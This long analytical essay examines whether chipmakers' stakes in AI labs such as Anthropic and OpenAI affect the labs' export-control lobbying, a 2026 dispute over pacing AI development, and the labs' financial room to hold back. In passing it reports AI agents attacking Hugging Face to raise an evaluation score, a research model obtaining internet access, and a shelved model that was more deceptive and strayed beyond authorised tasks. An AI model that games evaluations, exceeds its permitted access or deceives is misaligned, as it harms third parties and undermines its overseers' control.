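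Feith replied that Beijing wants self-reliance regardless of American export controls. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable controls to push it. The H200 affair supports this, because China can depend on American chips only if its government allows it, and Beijing seemed unwilling to do so.

Defenders of exports also argue that foreign sales pay for research. CSIS added that the controls had made American companies spend effort designing worse chips. The argument about research money was stronger when Nvidia was smaller. Its operating profit is now more than eight times its operating expenses, including research, so it can afford its research without sales to China. A smaller chipmaker such as AMD might need the money more.

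The case for denying China advanced American chips is that China can't replace them. Feith cites estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. IFP expected American production in 2026 to be equivalent to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Huawei's to between 62,000 and 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% as much. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained of limited access to advanced chips.

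Smuggling undermines the export controls but doesn't show that they are misguided, because buyers probably wouldn't smuggle Nvidia's chips if Huawei's were good enough. Epoch AI's middle estimate, which Feith quotes, is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Huang acknowledged on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China.

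Over the next few years, denying chips to China looks likely to slow Chinese labs more than it speeds up Huawei. The dependence argument concerns the years after that, and the evidence so far can't settle it.

### Anthropic after Nvidia's investment

Axios' *Meta tops big tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) reported that Anthropic was lobbying on export controls by the second quarter of 2025. The company lobbied on the GAIN AI Act in the third quarter. In November, Nvidia pledged to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

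Anthropic kept lobbying on export controls, which appear again in its lobbying reports for the first two quarters of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) put its lobbying spending at nearly $2 million in the second quarter, well above Nvidia's. The reports don't show which side a company took, but Anthropic's *2028* called for closing gaps in the controls. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also listed chip export controls among the policies the company had advocated. By then, Nvidia was a shareholder in Anthropic, which was campaigning against Nvidia's sales to China.

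This is evidence against the idea that suppliers can buy a lab's political support. Bertrand and colleagues found that companies' donations moved toward those of their new investors, but no similar shift is visible here. Nvidia's shares carry no votes, Anthropic can also run its models on Google's and Amazon's chips, and Nvidia knew Anthropic's position on export controls when it invested.

Anthropic could hold firm on export controls fairly easily, though, because they hurt its Chinese competitors. Supporting a policy that would cost both the lab and its suppliers money is a harder test. Amodei's essay proposes such a policy, with mandatory testing of models above a compute threshold and government power to block releases that pose unacceptable risks. Because such a law could delay Anthropic's own products, the proposal is somewhat better evidence of independence than the company's stand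 on chips for China.

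## The September 2026 dispute over slowing down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, welcomed the essay. Three days later, Jensen Huang told a conference that AI needed no new laws. Nvidia, Huang's company, had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so he was opposing what the leaders of those companies were asking for.

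### What Amodei proposed

The idea had been spreading since July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the attack had rattled Altman, who then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. One of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

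Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack showed agents going after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

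Under the proposal, labs would keep training models but improve them more slowly, taking enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders confirm it. Amodei set out three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. They check how the lab trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
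3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The other two depend on rivals and governments, so the essay did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone.

Amodei thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Amodei argued that with current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei also promised in the essay that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

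Shareholders would welcome that promise if it were true. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of technology executives' manifestos, found it suspiciously convenient for Anthropic. He agreed that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two straight quarters and was preparing to go public. If every lab slows down at the same time, the leader may keep its lead for longer. Amodei may be sincere and still propose something that benefits Anthropic's owners, who include Nvidia.

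### Altman and Musk

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described the call for a global slowdown as gaining support among the heads of the largest AI companies. Altman had called that same week for American regulation and an agreement between the United States and China. He also said that OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google, according to *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026).

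Musk's support is more surprising, because SpaceX owns a lab but also rents supercomputers to Anthropic. His disagreement with Huang suggests that selling compute isn't enough to turn a company against pacing. Anthropic pays SpaceX a flat fee, which slower training would not obviously reduce, whereas Nvidia needs a steady flow of new orders.

### How Huang's position changed

Huang had sounded more open to regulation earlier in the year.

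| Date in 2026 | What Huang said |
|---|---|
| 16 June | AI needs some government regulation and safety standards |
| August | A company that feels out of control should pause or pace its work |
| 15 September | "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" |
| 18 September | The industry should develop AI "as fast as we can" |
| 29 September | "Safety is how trust is earned" |

The June statement comes from an Associated Press interview, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'* (Boak, 2026). *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts the August remark with his later ones. He made the August remark around the time that President Trump telephoned him onstage at the All-In Summit to call fear of AI a hoax. Huang didn't repeat the word "hoax" and said only that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science.

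On 15 September Amodei and Huang appeared separately in the same keynote at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. Amodei wanted the AI industry to resist the temptation to blame rivals and examine its own record. He asked the audience to imagine a carmaker that believes it has the best safety record and sees a rival's car have an accident, perhaps because of its brakes. *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Huang later rejected new laws altogether. Huang made the "as fast as we can" remark on Friday, in an interview that CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* presented as a reply to industry leaders who wanted to pull back.

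Dina called Huang's September position the opposite of his August one, since he now wanted the industry to go as fast as possible "irrespective of anyone else". But the two positions can be reconciled. In August, Huang was talking about what a single company should do if it had lost control of its own work. That doesn't require its competitors to slow down, or a government to make them. On this reading, Huang accepted that one lab might need to stop and consistently rejected the coordinated part of Amodei's plan. His June remark is harder to reconcile with the September position, unless he meant that existing laws were already enough.

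### Huang's arguments

A financial motive doesn't make an argument wrong, so Huang's reasons deserve an answer of their own.

Huang's best-known claim is that there is a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he called predictions of extinction irresponsible and unscientific. Huang is much more confident than the evidence allows, and Dina notes that the labs themselves publish risk estimates and capability thresholds rather than claiming zero risk. More importantly, his claim doesn't answer Amodei, because a botnet that caused hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would be a good reason to slow down even if everyone survived.

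Huang also said that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. But withholding unsafe products doesn't prevent accidents while a company is training or testing a model. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

In June Huang had compared AI to the car, which people once portrayed as a killer of children. Society adapted by building sidewalks and crosswalks and by teaching children not to play in the street. The comparison supports the view that people can learn to live with a dangerous technology without banning it. It gives less support to the view that no new laws are needed, because governments built most of the crosswalks and made drivers stop at them. Society also had decades to adapt to cars, whereas Amodei complains that AI leaves too little time.

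The argument from benefits is stronger. Huang expects AI to speed up economic growth and scientific discovery, and more people would die if a medicine were delayed by a year. Amodei accepts this, and expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. They disagree about how likely a disaster is and whether extra time would prevent it. Amodei's forecast of a dangerous swarm within a year is an informed guess, so a reader who thinks it far too pessimistic could reasonably side with Huang.

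Huang's advice that a company should pause if it feels out of control is weak in practice, because the company has to notice that it has lost control and admit it while its competitors carry on. Embedded evaluators would help companies notice, and Huang could support their use while still opposing a joint slowdown.

### The White House accord

Trump invited the technology chiefs to lunch on 29 September, where six of them agreed to a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Huang, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman was presenting new products at an OpenAI event that day.

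The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as use, and that stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
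- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of the above

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The accord has no penalties or timetable, but Trump called it morally binding.

The accord contains a weaker form of the first step in Amodei's plan and part of the second. It provides for outside auditors, who might visit once a year, rather than embedded evaluators, who would be there all the time. The signatories will work on common safety standards, as Amodei wanted, but the accord doesn't limit how fast a lab may improve its models or how much compute it may use. It therefore costs chip sellers almost nothing, and could save them money if politicians accepted it as a substitute for a law.

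*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. They had sat together at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to the other guests, and Huang helped win their support, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Two of Politico's five sources also said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

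Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that at the lunch, just after the executives agreed to sign, Huang and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings. They said Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Journal's report.

Amodei told reporters outside the White House that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg also called it a start. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as finished and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

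Huang's help may have made the accord weaker, but the administration didn't need persuading. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said that day that the government preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Trump had already resisted calls for new safety rules. This White House probably wouldn't have accepted more than a light agreement, regardless of Nvidia's stakes in AI labs.

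### How the other companies behaved

If shares in AI labs made chipmakers oppose pacing, the companies with the largest stakes should have been the most hostile.

| Company | Interest in selling compute | Interest in frontier labs | Part in the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips | Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Huang opposed new laws, promoted the accord and signed it |
| Google | Mainly rents out its chips | Owns Google DeepMind and a large part of Anthropic | Signed; collaborating with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Altman |
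| Amazon | Mainly rents out its chips | Large stake in Anthropic | Jeff Bezos attended the lunch; Amazon did not sign |
| Microsoft | Rents out mostly other companies' chips | Large stake in OpenAI | Satya Nadella attended; Microsoft did not sign |
| AMD and Broadcom | Sell chips | Paid for Anthropic shares in November | Did not sign |
| SpaceX | Rents out supercomputers | Owns xAI | Musk welcomed pacing and signed |
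| Meta | Mainly buys chips | Trains its own models | Zuckerberg drafted the accord and signed it |

Google had far more at stake in Anthropic than Nvidia did, and the record suggests that it cooperated with the labs that wanted to slow down. The earlier comparison of break-even stakes would predict this, since a large shareholder has more to gain from a truce. But Google also runs its own lab, so it would have an interest in agreeing on safety standards with its competitors even if it owned no shares in Anthropic.

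Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, and their absence is hard to interpret. A company might refuse to sign because it dislikes outside audits, thinks the accord is too weak, or wants more time for its lawyers to read it. Both companies do business with labs that did sign. Their absence doesn't show that they oppose pacing, because the accord wouldn't have slowed anyone down.

AMD and Broadcom come closest to being chip sellers without lab shares, since neither paid for its Anthropic stock until November. If they had campaigned against pacing as loudly as Huang, that would be good evidence that chip sales are enough to explain his position. Their silence would be weaker evidence, because they would benefit from Nvidia's campaign without joining it, as Olson's theory of small groups predicts.

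Nvidia's signature is odd because the accord is addressed to companies that train frontier models. Nvidia develops AI systems, but its customers would do most of the work of setting up the four layers.

Zuckerberg is the most useful comparison with Huang, because both have largely dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence, according to the Politico report that Stan cites. Meta buys chips, and lower demand from other labs might make them cheaper, so a technology executive can reach Huang's position without a financial stake in selling chips. But Meta had a different financial reason to oppose a slowdown. It was competing with labs that were ahead of it, and a rule that slowed everyone equally could have kept it behind. Zuckerberg's stated reason for the audits was that the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,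 Safety Promises*.

### Why Huang opposed pacing

By Huang's own figures, a mild slowdown should not have threatened Nvidia's chip sales, the most obvious reason for him to oppose one. Even if labs accounted for half of the unmet demand he described in August, enough other customers were waiting that labs could have cut their purchases by about 35% before Nvidia's sales fell. Amodei's proposal was milder than that, since labs would keep training.

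So if sales were the reason, Huang must have been thinking further ahead. A limit on the rate of progress might become stricter, or customers might expect less from future models and order fewer chips. Investors could also react before either happened, because Nvidia's value depends on the expectation that AI will keep growing very quickly. Three of its best-known customers had just said publicly that AI should grow more slowly.

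Amodei's plan also supported export controls, which Nvidia was already fighting. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the international step as seeking cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

The shareholdings are a much weaker explanation for the hardening of Huang's views. Nvidia had made its big commitments to OpenAI and Anthropic by February, before the June interview in which Huang accepted some regulation, and its stake in the labs changed little between June and September. But during those months the labs' leaders began asking for a slowdown, which made it a realistic threat to sales.

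A political motive would also fit the timing. By September President Trump was calling fear of AI a hoax, and Nvidia needed the administration's help against the chip bills in Congress. Publicly agreeing with Trump about speed was an easy way to stay in favour. Huang also led the campaign to rename AI "super intelligence", and corrected himself onstage when he forgot to use the new term. But a political motive would still have been about sales, because Nvidia wanted Trump's permission to sell chips.

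Huang may also believe what he said. He refused to call the fear of AI a hoax with the president on the telephone, which suggests he wasn't just repeating the official line. He was optimistic about AI long before this dispute, and people who build a technology often are. But nobody can know what he would have said if Nvidia had nothing to lose from a slowdown.

Sales and politics explain the episode well, without the shares in AI labs as an additional cause. Sincere optimism may have made it easier for Huang to act on those motives.

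### A shareholder against its own investments

Nvidia bought about $10 billion more of Anthropic in November, two months after the essay. An ordinary investor who disagreed with the heads of three companies in its portfolio about their industry's future might have sold, or at least stopped buying.

One explanation is that Nvidia doesn't behave mainly as an investor in these labs. If pacing made its stakes 10% more valuable, a small loss of chip sales would cancel the gain, as with export controls. Because the shares mattered so little by comparison, Huang had no strong financial reason to defer to the labs' judgement about what was good for them. Buying more of Anthropic still made sense if it helped to sell chips.

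Alternatively, Huang may have thought that Amodei and Altman were wrong about their companies' interests. Lab heads can want things that cost their shareholders money, and shareholders are entitled to object. In that case, Nvidia's shares in the labs would give it a second reason to oppose pacing.

The labs' valuations are some evidence against that view. In late September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, despite Altman's support for a slowdown. Anthropic sold shares in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Investors evidently didn't regard the call for pacing as a disaster for either lab, though they may have thought that no slowdown would happen.

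In this dispute, chipmakers' shares in AI labs don't seem to have swayed either side's political views. Anthropic moved further from Nvidia's position. In the November essay, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The essay still rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Nvidia showed no sign of adopting Anthropic's view.

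Amodei signed an accord that Huang had helped gather support for, and it was far weaker than the plan in the September essay. Nothing in the accounts of the lunch suggests that Nvidia used its investment to persuade Amodei. The president hosted the lunch, and Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman to Trump's supporters, so Anthropic had ample reason to sign without pressure from Nvidia, which had no votes as a shareholder.

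The labs were also only talking about slowing down. A lab gives up nothing by calling for a slowdown as long as nobody else agrees to one, and its contracts may still require it to pay for more compute every month. The public quarrel shows whether Nvidia's money kept the labs quiet, but not whether the money would keep them from slowing down.

### Nvidia without Huang

Almost everything known about Nvidia's attitude to pacing comes from Huang, who co-founded the company and speaks for it so often that his opinions are hard to tell apart from its policy.

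Huang resigned on 12 November for reasons unrelated to this dispute. His resignation offered a chance to separate them, but Colette Kress ran the company for only 11 days before he returned.

Nvidia's main public actions in that time were reporting its quarterly results and completing a purchase of Anthropic shares planned under Huang. The purchase shows that Nvidia kept investing in the most prominent advocate of pacing, but not whether Kress agreed with Huang about how fast AI should advance. An interim chief executive in the middle of a scandal would have had little reason to start a new dispute or settle an existing one.

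Earlier evidence suggests that a different chief executive might have changed Nvidia's tone more than its policy. The company's July filing had already listed AI rules as a risk to its business. In August, Kress told investors that a shortage of computing power was holding the labs back. Her remark is more cautious than "as fast as we can", but it is still an argument for selling the labs more chips.

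## How supplier money limits a lab's freedom to hold back

Premise 5 is about restraint, meaning a lab's choice to delay, shrink or cancel a training run or release for safety reasons. If supplier money makes restraint too expensive, chipmakers can keep AI development moving quickly without lobbying anyone.

A supplier that controlled a lab could order it to keep training. If the lab only depends on the supplier, it can still decide to stop, but the supplier can penalize the lab by withholding chips or money. The lab may also owe payments whether or not it trains.

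### Votes and vetoes

Anthropic's suppliers own more than a quarter of the company but have almost no formal control over it. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the suppliers' non-voting Class N shares carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares. A supplier can never vote these shares itself, but they generally become voting shares if it sells them to an unrelated buyer. Fortune (2026) reported that a contract also limits Google's stake to 15%.

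Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote. That vote elects three of the seven directors, according to Zinner, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Even so, Amazon, Google and Nvidia couldn't vote the directors out for pausing, even together.

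Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against its stated purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This should make it harder for a shareholder to challenge in court a decision to delay a product for safety reasons.

Less is public about Nvidia's rights in OpenAI. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Nvidia would receive non-voting shares under its original $100 billion plan, but the $30 billion investment that followed may have different terms. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation has appointed the company's directors, and Microsoft, which owns about 27% of the shares, does not control the board.

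Contracts can give an investor influence that its shares don't. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 report by US Federal Trade Commission staff, covers Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. To varying degrees, the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue, consultation rights, some control rights and some exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, and the investors received confidential technical and financial information. The staff worried that labs would find it hard to switch suppliers and that rival developers would struggle to get computing power.

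The study was about competition, so it gives no direct evidence on safety decisions, and it did not cover Nvidia. A right to be consulted is much weaker than a veto. It might let a cloud company hear about a planned pause early and argue against it, but the lab could still pause.

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through their cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Each company therefore sees some of Anthropic's prices and terms, and could promote its own models to the same customers if Anthropic's fell behind during a pause.

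### Chips, cash and guarantees

The simplest way for a supplier to pressure a lab is to decide who gets scarce chips. Anthropic warns investors that cloud companies may prioritize their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". A supplier that disliked a lab's caution could serve other customers first, and outsiders would have trouble telling this from an ordinary shortage.

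Computing is cheaper when a lab commits years ahead to paying for it, but that commitment limits its freedom to stop. A lab that gave up capacity during a pause might have to rent at short notice afterwards, which is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which it told investors cost much more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that this short-term computing was one of the two main causes of that quarter's loss.

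The SpaceX deal seems to be the expensive, flexible kind. Either side can end the $1.25 billion-a-month agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing (quoted in Willison, 2026), so it is a much weaker commitment than its 2029 end date suggests. The investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counts two agreements by November, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic can give notice on the first from January 2027 and on the second from March. But SpaceX can also give notice, and it owns a competing lab.

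Suppliers also hold back some of the money they have promised. Rijo found that Google's remaining commitment to Anthropic is conditional and that the contracts let Google tie the funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out. If a long pause made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose the money just when it needed it. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Amazon has offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity and expires 30 months after Anthropic's stock-market listing.

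Anthropic can use Broadcom's $42 billion of financing only to pay rent on Broadcom's equipment, so the money would be little help with other expenses during a pause. The interest rate also rises from 9% to 13% during what the contract calls a Breach Period.

Most of these levers are weaker than they were in October. Google and AMD bought shares in November, which turned $12.5 billion of conditional money into cash that Anthropic already has. Another $12.5 billion they promised is still conditional, but that is equal to only about 5% of the money Anthropic now holds. Zinner also points out that the existence of such contract rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

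OpenAI probably depends more on a single supplier. Under the original $100 billion plan, Nvidia would have paid in stages as OpenAI put each gigawatt of Nvidia systems into operation, so building more slowly would have delayed the money. A pause that hurt OpenAI's revenue could also delay the credit rating that would free it from Nvidia's Ohio guarantee.

Having several suppliers gives each one less power over a lab. Anthropic uses Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, and its largest cloud commitment, to Google, is less than 14% of what it has promised to spend. That share understates Google's importance, because Broadcom also supplies Anthropic with chips it develops with Google. Switching suppliers takes engineering work, and as long as every supplier is short of chips, a lab that loses one can't simply order more from the others.

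### AMD's warrants

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips. In return, AMD gave it a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the first block of shares when the first gigawatt is in place and the rest as its purchases grow to six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach rising targets, up to $600.

The warrant works like a rebate. Suppose OpenAI earns the shares evenly, about 26.7 million per gigawatt, the shares trade at $300, and the chips for one gigawatt cost $20 billion. OpenAI then gets back $8 billion in shares, or 40% of the price. If it cancelled the last two gigawatts for safety reasons, it would save $40 billion on chips but give up $16 billion in shares, for a net saving of $24 billion.

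Under the warrant, OpenAI earns shares by deploying chips, whatever it uses them for. It could stop training and still earn the shares by running existing models on the new machines. So the warrant discourages OpenAI from buying less computing power, but not from stopping training.

The price targets matter more in a slowdown across the whole industry. If investors sold AMD because they expected AI to grow more slowly, OpenAI could miss out on the later blocks of shares even after buying every chip it had promised to. At $600 a share, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion. Chipmakers own shares in labs, and this warrant also gives a lab a large stake in its supplier's share price, and therefore in investors' enthusiasm for AI.

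### When stopping saves nothing

Anthropic's largest cloud contracts are take-or-pay. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the minimum amounts:

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix it; otherwise pays the difference |
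| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |

A take-or-pay contract requires a lab to pay for computing power whether or not it uses it. Such contracts weaken one of the more hopeful arguments for a joint pause, which is that labs would save a great deal of money on training. If a lab spent $10 billion a quarter on computing, half of it for training, and paid only for what it used, pausing for one quarter would save it $5 billion. Under a take-or-pay contract, it would save nothing unless it found another use for the machines. Another training run therefore looks almost free to the lab.

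The same terms make a pause easier for the supplier to accept. Amazon collects its minimum whether Anthropic trains or not, so the contract gives it little reason to object to a short pause. Its shares are another matter. Lichtenberg puts Amazon's holding at about $161 billion at the offering price, so a 30% fall would cost it $48 billion. (The earlier figure of $219 billion applied Amazon's percentage to a company valuation that probably includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue.)

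The lab's best way around this limit is to use its training machines to serve customers. It should find buyers easily during the token shortage described in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026).

Anthropic's accounts suggest that a lab could earn a lot by selling customers the computing power a pause would free. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year. If that share held, about $2.7 billion of computing brought in $17.0 billion of revenue, or more than $6 for each dollar. If a pause freed a tenth of Anthropic's computing power and the extra customers paid only a third as much per dollar of computing, Anthropic would still gain about $2 billion a quarter. It would earn less per freed machine if a pause freed half its machines, because it would have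 to cut prices to sell that much computing power.

The extra income would last only as long as customers wanted the existing models, and evidence on how quickly they lose interest is limited. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, after a period of weaker model quality. Its revenue still grew by 47%, though the dollar increase fell to $5.4 billion from $6.8 billion the previous quarter. That is reassuring about a delay of a few months, but it is much weaker evidence about a lab that makes no progress for a year while its rivals keep training.

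### How long could Anthropic keep paying?

Mowshowitz calculated in October that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and commitments of roughly $800 billion. The payments are spread over two decades, which makes the gap less alarming than it looks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule from a later version of the filing, which has a higher total. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

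Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June they had signed up for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two thirds of what Anthropic earned in the following quarter. Anthropic says in its filing that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

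How long could it hold out if revenue stopped growing? The estimate below uses these assumptions:

- Anthropic starts in October 2026 with $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. The stock-market offering and the suppliers' share purchases then bring in about $117 billion after fees, for a total of $249 billion.
- Revenue either stays at its third-quarter level, $67.8 billion a year, or falls 30% at once to $47.5 billion.
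- Costs other than computing stay at about $18.2 billion a year. This figure comes from the quarter's adjusted operating margin of 15%.
- Anthropic makes every scheduled payment, spread evenly within each period. That means $70.7 billion in the first year and about $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030.
- It signs no new contracts and raises no more money.

The amount it has to find each year is:

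shortfall = scheduled payments + other costs − revenue

With frozen revenue, the first year's shortfall is 70.7 + 18.2 − 67.8, or $21.1 billion.

| | Revenue frozen | Revenue down 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in the year to September 2027 | $21.1 billion | $41.4 billion |
| Shortfall per year from then to the end of 2030 | $67.6 billion | $87.9 billion |
| Money runs out, without the November share sales | Spring 2029 | Autumn 2028 |
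| Money runs out, with the November share sales | Not before 2031 | Early 2030 |

Anthropic could therefore afford to pause for six months. Freezing its revenue for that long would use up about $10.5 billion, or 4% of its money. But it couldn't afford several years without growth. Even in the better case, it would reach 2031 with only $8 billion left, so it would run out if its bills were slightly higher. After that, payments would average about $30 billion a year, which frozen revenue could cover if they were spread evenly.

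Assuming frozen revenue is pessimistic for a company whose sales grew twelvefold in a year. Even in Cape Fear Advisors' slowdown scenario, Anthropic earns $81.7 billion over the next four quarters. Also, payments will probably start lower and rise towards 2030, which would make the money last somewhat longer.

Anthropic may also avoid some of the payments. Cape Fear Advisors reports that about $213.8 billion of its commitments either come with a right to cancel or depend on conditions, such as whether a partner can finance its data centre. If half of that fell away before 2031, Anthropic would survive until then even with revenue down 30%, with about $29 billion to spare. But Anthropic can't make this happen on its own, because some of the conditions depend on other companies. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to Lambda, a data-centre company, ends if Lambda doesn't secure a lease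 for the building.

Public investors, not suppliers, provided most of the money that would get Anthropic through a pause. Without the $26 billion that suppliers paid in November, Anthropic would run out of money about three and a half months sooner in the worse case. Before November, Amazon and Google had also invested about $41 billion, when Anthropic had few other sources of money on that scale. At least for Anthropic, supplier money now seems less of a constraint than it did a year ago. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) similarly concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the growth of frontier computing.

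Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is weaker than expected. That leaves a reserve, but a pause and weak demand would both draw on it, so a lab is least able to afford holding back when demand is already weak.

Future contracts could also use up the reserve. Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing has roughly quadrupled each year since 2023. At that pace, it would spend about $100 billion in the year to September 2027, $30 billion more than it has committed. Anthropic is still free not to spend that $30 billion, but its total commitments grew by $5.5 billion between two versions of the filing dated eight days apart.

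### OpenAI held back anyway

OpenAI is in a much weaker financial position. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It still held back three times in about six weeks. If supplier money stopped labs from holding back, OpenAI should have been one of the last labs to hold back.

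On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI, 2026). Meanwhile it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

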